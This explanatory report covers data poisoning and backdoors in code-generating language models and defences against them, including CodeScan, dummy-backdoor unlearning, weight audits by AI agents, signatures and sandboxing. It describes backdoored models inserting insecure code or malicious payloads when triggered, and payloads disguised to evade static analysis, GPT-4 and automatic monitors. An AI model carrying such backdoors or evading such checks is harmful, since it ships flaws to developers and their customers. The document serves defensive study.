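This example uses invented numbers to show how these stages combine. Suppose that a company's developers send a poisoned model 100,000 requests, 1 per cent of which concern the task the attacker has targeted. The model inserts the flaw in 80 per cent of those. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the flaws, and automatic scanners catch half of the rest, leaving 160 undetected.

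flaws shipped = requests × share on target task × insertion rate × (1 − reviewers' catch rate) × (1 − scanners' catch rate)

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 160

Without human review, the scanners would face all 800 flaws and 400 would ship. In this example, then, review prevents 240.

The calculation assumes that reviewers and scanners catch flaws independently, so scanners do equally well on the flaws that reviewers miss and the ones they find. In practice, both may catch the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones. If reviewers still caught 480 of the 800 flaws and scanners 400, but reviewers also caught every flaw that scanners did, 320 would ship. None would ship if the two sets of caught flaws overlapped as little as possible.

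Whether the flaw is caught in one program may also depend on whether it is caught in others. The attacker has planted the same flaw 800 times, so a scanner with a suitable rule might find nearly every copy and a scanner without one might find none. Likewise, one reviewer who recognises the flaw and warns the rest of the company could expose every copy. A catch rate of one half, averaged over many possible attacks, would then be a poor predictor of the result of any single attack.

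Research can supply some of the inputs better than others:

| Input | Invented value | What evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests on the target task | 1% | None in these studies; a company could count its own requests |
| Insertion rate | 80% | Poisoning experiments, each under its own test conditions |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 60% | No direct measurement for planted flaws |
| Scanners' catch rate | 50% | Tests of particular scanners on particular flaws |

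The reviewers' catch rate is the weakest of these, and 60 per cent looks too high. Oh and colleagues' generation group avoided only seven of 40 planted flaws, and Ryu and colleagues recorded no one in their main study recognising one. But those participants were accepting code for their own use, and a reviewer whose job is to look for faults might do better.

He and colleagues' data suggest a limit on how many planted flaws reviewers would catch at a company like theirs. Reviewers who catch a flaw will normally say so in a comment, and only about 21 per cent of pull requests received a comment from a person. If changes with planted flaws drew comments no more often than other changes, and reviewers caught every flaw in the changes they commented on, 316 of the 800 planted flaws would still get past both reviewers and scanners.

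The attacker would have caused only some of the shipped flaws. If an unaltered model wrote the same flaw in 10 per cent of the relevant programs, 20 flaws would have shipped anyway under the original assumptions, and the poisoning would account for the other 140. The calculation also leaves out commands that a coding agent runs by itself.

The company would be unlikely to notice the attack from its reversion rate. Even if it eventually found all 160 flawed changes and reverted each one separately, those reversions would be about 0.16 per cent of its pull requests, assuming each request led to one pull request.

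## Tests of ways to detect and prevent the attack

Reviewers and scanners check code only after a poisoned model has written it. Defenders can also act earlier, by cleaning the training data or testing the model, or later, by limiting what the code can do on the machine that runs it. All of these defences require the defender to have some advance knowledge, and researchers have measured some far more thoroughly than others.

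### Cleaning the training data

A company that trains a model can search its data for poisoned examples. Filters for harmful text are of little use for this. OpenAI's moderation filter, for example, accepted the GPT-4 link dataset. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three methods that examine either the code itself or a model's reaction to each example. The attack had no trigger. It kept each poisoned example's plain-English description but replaced the safe Python code with vulnerable code that did the same job.

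Two of the methods require the defender to train a model on the suspect data first. One of them, spectral signature analysis, takes the list of numbers with which the model represents each example, finds the direction in which these lists vary most, and scores each example by its distance along that direction:

score(xᵢ) = [ (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v ]²

Here R(xᵢ) is the representation of example i, R̄ is the average representation and v is the direction. The examples with the highest scores are treated as suspect. The other method, activation clustering, sorts the examples into two groups by the model's internal activity and treats one group as possibly poisoned.

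Both methods rely on poisoned examples standing out, as they plausibly do when they all contain the same odd trigger. Improta's poisoned examples had ordinary descriptions, and neither method could separate them from the clean ones. The third method, a scan with Semgrep, needs a rule for the flaw but no trained model. It raised false alarms and missed flaws. Semgrep had done much better on Aghakhani and colleagues' openly planted Jinja calls, but that was a single flaw for which a rule already existed, whereas Improta's examples covered many kinds of flaw.

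Defenders who rewrite all the training data don't have to find the poisoned examples. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite every training example after giving it a few similar ones from a trusted collection. They tested this against five backdoors in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 74.6 per cent without a defence, 40.2 per cent with rewriting alone and 30.7 per cent with rewriting that used trusted examples. In a timing test, the whole process took 39 per cent longer than training without a defence.

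The method also helped against poisoning without a trigger. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2 per cent of which were harmful, the four models complied with an average of 69 per cent of harmful requests. Rewriting the examples before fine-tuning reduced this to 31 per cent.

All these attacks made chat models comply with harmful requests, and Halloran and Bhatt did not test insecure code. A rewriter can probably detect instructions for a crime more easily than an unsafe function call that fits its context. It would also have to remove the flaw without breaking the program, and the trusted collection would have to contain secure code. The defender must also trust the rewriter, which in this experiment was an "abliterated" model, altered not to refuse requests.

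### How CodeScan tests a finished model

People who download a model or pay to use one usually don't have its training data, so they can't clean it. CodeScan, which Yan, Arora and colleagues tested on 117 models, requires only the ability to send the model prompts and read its answers.

It does not need the trigger, because a poisoned model has learned which tokens follow one another in the payload. Once the first token of the payload is in place, the model tends to produce the rest even if the trigger is absent. The tester does not know the first token, so CodeScan tries the tokens in a vocabulary one after another:

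1. The defender names a flaw, such as the direct Jinja call in a Flask page, and collects 20 harmless pieces of code that stop just before the line where the flaw could go.
2. CodeScan adds one token to the end of each piece and has the model continue it for up to 60 tokens.
3. It turns each line of the continuations into a syntax tree, which describes the line's grammatical structure, and replaces names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Two lines that open different files then look the same.
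4. It groups the 20 continuations by structure, line by line, and looks for a structure that keeps recurring.
5. A language model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether the recurring code contains the named flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. If not, CodeScan goes back to step 2 with the next token.

In step 4, a structure clearly dominates if more than five continuations share it and it is at least twice as common as the next one. When there is no clear winner, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the continuations are spread:

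H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. H reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K groups are the same size. If H is above 85 per cent of that maximum, CodeScan treats the continuations as having diverged and stops comparing further lines. Otherwise, it follows the two largest groups.

If the 20 continuations form groups of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first group dominates. With groups of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, the entropy is about 99 per cent of the maximum and CodeScan stops. With groups of 9, 9, 1 and 1, the entropy is 73 per cent of the maximum, so both large groups remain in the search.

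BAIT, an earlier method for language models in general, also supplies possible first tokens, but it looks for a continuation that the model gives a high probability whatever the prompt. This works badly on code. A model that has learned to write the unsafe Jinja call will use a different file name in each program, so BAIT may treat the calls as unrelated. BAIT can also mistake repetitive but harmless code for a payload. For example, a model may list January, February and March after the word "month" in any program. CodeScan could make the same mistake without its check for a flaw, because the list of months also has a constant structure.

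### How accurate CodeScan is

Of the 117 models, 111 had about 7 billion parameters and came from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families. Eighty-four of these were poisoned and 27 were clean. The other six models were larger, and all had backdoors. Yan and colleagues poisoned the models with the SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker attacks, both with and without an added trigger. The attacks used the same three flaws as the CodeBreaker study, in Jinja calls, web requests and sockets.

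They report a detection accuracy of over 97 per cent and an average F1 score of about 0.98. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of poisoned models found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An alarm counted as correct only if the recovered code contained the planted flaw. The table compares CodeScan with BAIT, with a version of BAIT that also checks for the flaw, and with the flaw check used alone, without the comparison of structures:

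| Method | F1 score: Jinja call, web request, socket | Clean models flagged | Average time on poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 0.97, 1.00, 0.98 | 2 of 27 | 58 minutes |
| BAIT | 0.24, 0.06, 0.22 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with flaw check | 0.38, 0.28, 0.27 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| Flaw check alone | 0.91, 0.98, 0.98 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |

BAIT recovered the payload from only 36 of the 84 poisoned models even when the researchers supplied the correct first token, so finding that token was not its only weakness. CodeScan recovered the payload from 82.

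The flaw check alone was almost as accurate as CodeScan. This suggests that GPT-5 mini does most of the detecting, and that comparing structures mainly saves time and money. For the web-request flaw, GPT-5 mini cost an average of about two cents with the structure comparison and $2.68 without it.

CodeScan falsely flagged two of 27 clean models, a rate of 7.4 per cent with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 2 to 23 per cent. Even at the measured rate, if one model in 10,000 were tampered with, CodeScan would flag about 740 clean models for each tampered one, so an alarm is a reason to investigate further, not proof of tampering. The average scan time of 58 minutes is for poisoned models, where the scan stops as soon as it finds the flaw. A scan of a clean model could run longer, up to the experiment's six-hour limit.

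Using fewer poisoned examples, which an attacker might try in order to evade CodeScan, did not hide the payload on CodeLlama. CodeScan recovered the Jinja payload even at poison rates too low for the attack to succeed often. The team also put three differently structured versions of the payload into one model. CodeScan found two and missed the third, which the model seldom produced even with the trigger.

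CodeScan's main requirement is that the defender name the class of flaw to scan for. Yan and colleagues got good results with two further classes, path traversal and unsafe data loading, but a scan for those will not reveal a weak encryption setting. A company can reasonably begin with the flaws that would hurt it most. The added triggers in these tests were comments or lines of code, so it is unclear whether CodeScan would find a backdoor like Mada's, which depended on the project as a whole.

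CodeScan is also poorly suited to malicious links. When it compares structures, it replaces constants with placeholders, and a web address is normally a constant. Even if it recovered the address afterwards, the language model would have to identify it as an attacker's.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who has the model's parameters can also try to remove a backdoor without first proving that one exists. Ordinary training on good behaviour often fails because the training data doesn't contain the trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* by adding a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, then removing that backdoor through training.

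They had found that different triggers for the same bad behaviour change a model's internal activity in similar ways, so training the model to respond properly to the known trigger might also disable the unknown one. They used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the success rates of three unknown backdoors fell from 84, 93 and 78 per cent to 1, 7 and 2 per cent. Fine-tuning on examples of proper refusals, without a dummy trigger, left them at 58, 88 and 24 per cent.

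*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to lose one backdoor could remove several others. It suggests that developers could plant and remove their own backdoors during training as a form of vaccination.

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. They mainly tested backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. A dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove a backdoor of this kind. They did not test code. To protect a code model, a defender would have to guess at least that the attacker wanted insecure code, and possibly which flaw the attacker wanted in it.

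The best result on code comes from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). Its method finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates responses to triggered prompts from other responses, then removes the component along that direction. This reduced the success rate of two code-injection backdoors to zero, while the best competing defence left the rates at 74 and 33 per cent. It worked less well on backdoors that made a model refuse requests, which still succeeded up to 15.5 per cent of the time.

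Researchers can report attack success rates because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. A company that applies the same method to a suspect model does not know the triggers, so it cannot measure the rate before or after treatment. It will not know whether the model had a backdoor or whether the method removed it.

### AI agents as auditors of model weights

An auditor with access to a model's parameters can also inspect them for signs of tampering. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in *Lazare, veni foras*, the paper that introduced Microsoft's Lazarus technique. Each agent examined 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones, with a separate session of up to two hours per checkpoint. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original model for comparison and no hints about the trigger,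 the payload or where to look.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

An alarm from either agent was strong evidence of an edit, since the two raised only three false alarms in total. Neither agent could establish that a model was unedited, because Astra never judged any checkpoint clean and a third of those that Opus judged clean had been edited.

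The researchers then used the agents' approach and their own knowledge of the attack to build a fixed test based on five measurements of the weights. On 66 checkpoints not used to develop it, the test caught 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4 per cent; Wilson interval 78 to 97 per cent) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent; Wilson interval 3 to 25 per cent).

These rates may be too optimistic for other models. All the edited checkpoints were variants of three models, so close relatives of the test cases were probably among those used to develop the test. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one family of edits. Microsoft's claim that agents can spot such edits is therefore fair for Lazarus, but the experiment provides no evidence about backdoors from fine-tuning, such as Kerkoporta's.

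Pogorelec quotes a statement in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. To make that comparison, the defender has to know which weights are original.

### Signatures and the dispute over inspection

A digital signature can show who signed a checkpoint and whether it has changed since. The publisher calculates a hash of the checkpoint and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. If someone later changes even one parameter, the check fails. A company that checks the signature again before loading a model can therefore detect changes made by an attacker who broke into its storage after the model was signed. Like a plain hash check, a signature also exposes altered copies of an official release.

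A signature does not prevent tampering before the publisher signs the model, whether by an employee or through poisoned training data. A criminal can also sign a malicious model under their own name. Zeng and colleagues write that provenance shows who signed a model and whether it has changed, "not whether it is safe". They recommend a signed record of the model's base and later fine-tuning. An auditor can use this record for comparison, but its accuracy still depends on the signer's honesty.

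Semgrep and the blog flyingpenguin both want better records of origin and independent checks. Their main disagreement is over how far proof of origin can make up for the difficulty of inspecting a model.

Semgrep's strongest argument is that buyers cannot have an expert take a model apart as a last resort, as they can with ordinary software. They cannot rely on benchmarks either, since a developer can tune a model to pass them, and a model may have inherited something from an earlier stage of training that nobody thinks to test for. Semgrep therefore wants independent auditors to examine the data, the filtering and the training, as well as the finished model.

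According to flyingpenguin, the main problem is integrity: whether the model is the one its maker released, and whether its history is what the maker claims. Signatures and records can protect integrity even if nobody understands the weights. Open weights help, because the user has a fixed file to check and auditors can study it, whereas the provider of a closed model can replace it without customers noticing. The blog also cites probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's probes separated triggered from normal behaviour in its own backdoored models almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.)

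The blog also draws a different lesson from Thompson's compiler, based on the programmer David Wheeler's method for catching such a compiler. Wheeler's method rebuilds the compiler from its source with the help of a second, independent compiler and compares the results. The equivalent for a model would be to retrain it from verified data, which outsiders can do only if the data is public.

Recent experiments support parts of both arguments. The agents found Lazarus edits without the original weights, so inspection can reveal some tampering and Semgrep is a little too pessimistic. But Opus also approved 47 edited models. Later research cited by Halloran and Bhatt found the kind of detection used in Anthropic's probes brittle and highly dependent on the share of poisoned data, so the probes are weaker evidence than their score suggests. CodeScan works through prompts alone, which contradicts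 the blog's claim that every detection method requires access to something like the weights.

Retraining is a good answer in principle, but most open-weight models come without their training data, and few customers could afford to repeat the training of a large one. Wheeler's check also requires an exact match, which repeated training runs do not usually produce. flyingpenguin has the better case about copies that a stranger has altered, because a signature or hash easily exposes them, while Semgrep does about a model that was already bad when its maker signed it.

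### Checks on the generated code

A defender can also check the code a model generates without deciding whether to trust the model. Static analysis can do this without knowledge of the attack, but it needs a rule that matches the flaw. It can catch the openly written payloads of SIMPLE, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, but CodeBreaker disguises its payloads to evade static analysis.

Language models have become much better at recognising disguised flaws. Yan and colleagues collected 300 vulnerable samples of 15 kinds, half disguised to evade static analysis and half to evade GPT-4. These are the shares that each model identified, first with no hint and then when asked about the specific flaw:

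| Detector | Made to evade static analysis | Made to evade GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0%, then 67.3% | 12.0%, then 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7%, then 100% | 94.7%, then 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3%, then 99.3% | 88.7%, then 100% |

The samples were all vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every program would have scored 100 per cent. The test shows that newer models miss few of these flaws, but it doesn't measure how often they would flag secure code. Attackers can also use newer models. The team used GPT-5 to make one payload that GPT-5 itself failed to detect, but CodeScan still recovered it from a poisoned CodeLlama model.

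Neither kind of check can identify who controls an unfamiliar web address. A list of approved domains avoids this problem by rejecting every address not on it. The defender needs to know which sites the company's software requires, but not which sites are malicious. Such a list would stop a script from downloading a file from a newly registered domain, which a list of known scam sites would probably miss. The approved list offers less protection if one of its sites hosts files from many publishers, and it needs updating whenever a project legitimately needs a new site.

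A list of approved packages works in the same way against package names that a model invented and an attacker then registered. It does not stop a malicious release of a package on the list, such as the two poisoned releases of Microsoft's agent framework. Approving exact versions and checking their hashes would stop a new malicious release until somebody approved it. None of the experiments on poisoned code models measured how much either kind of list would reduce the attack's success.

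### Limits on the machine that runs the code

Checks on saved code do not stop a command that a coding agent runs by itself, so the remaining defence is to limit what the command can do. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. Zeng and colleagues also recommend keeping logs of commands, file changes and network connections.

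A defender can use these measures without knowing the trigger, the payload, or whether anyone has tampered with the model, but must know what the agent needs for its work. Those needs are not always obvious in advance. An agent that installs packages must reach at least one outside server, and one that repairs a program must be able to change that program's files.

Blocking connections to unapproved servers should stop the Kerkoporta payload that gives the attacker control of the machine, and should keep the one that copies the user's commands from sending them out. It would not stop the payload that deletes the project, but a sandbox containing only a copy of the project would limit the loss to the agent's unsaved work. Requiring approval could stop all three payloads, but only if the user reads the command and recognises the danger.

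These are predictions based on how the payloads work, and Microsoft gives no measurements of how many attacks its recommendations would prevent. *Malice in Agentland* does measure how well monitoring works. Most of the automatic monitors it tested either missed the attacks or flagged a large share of harmless actions, so a log that only a program checks may not be much protection.

Restrictions on the developer's machine also do little against insecure code or a malicious link in a finished product. The insecure code does no harm in the sandbox, and the program may not use the link until customers run it on their own computers, where the developer's network rules do not apply.
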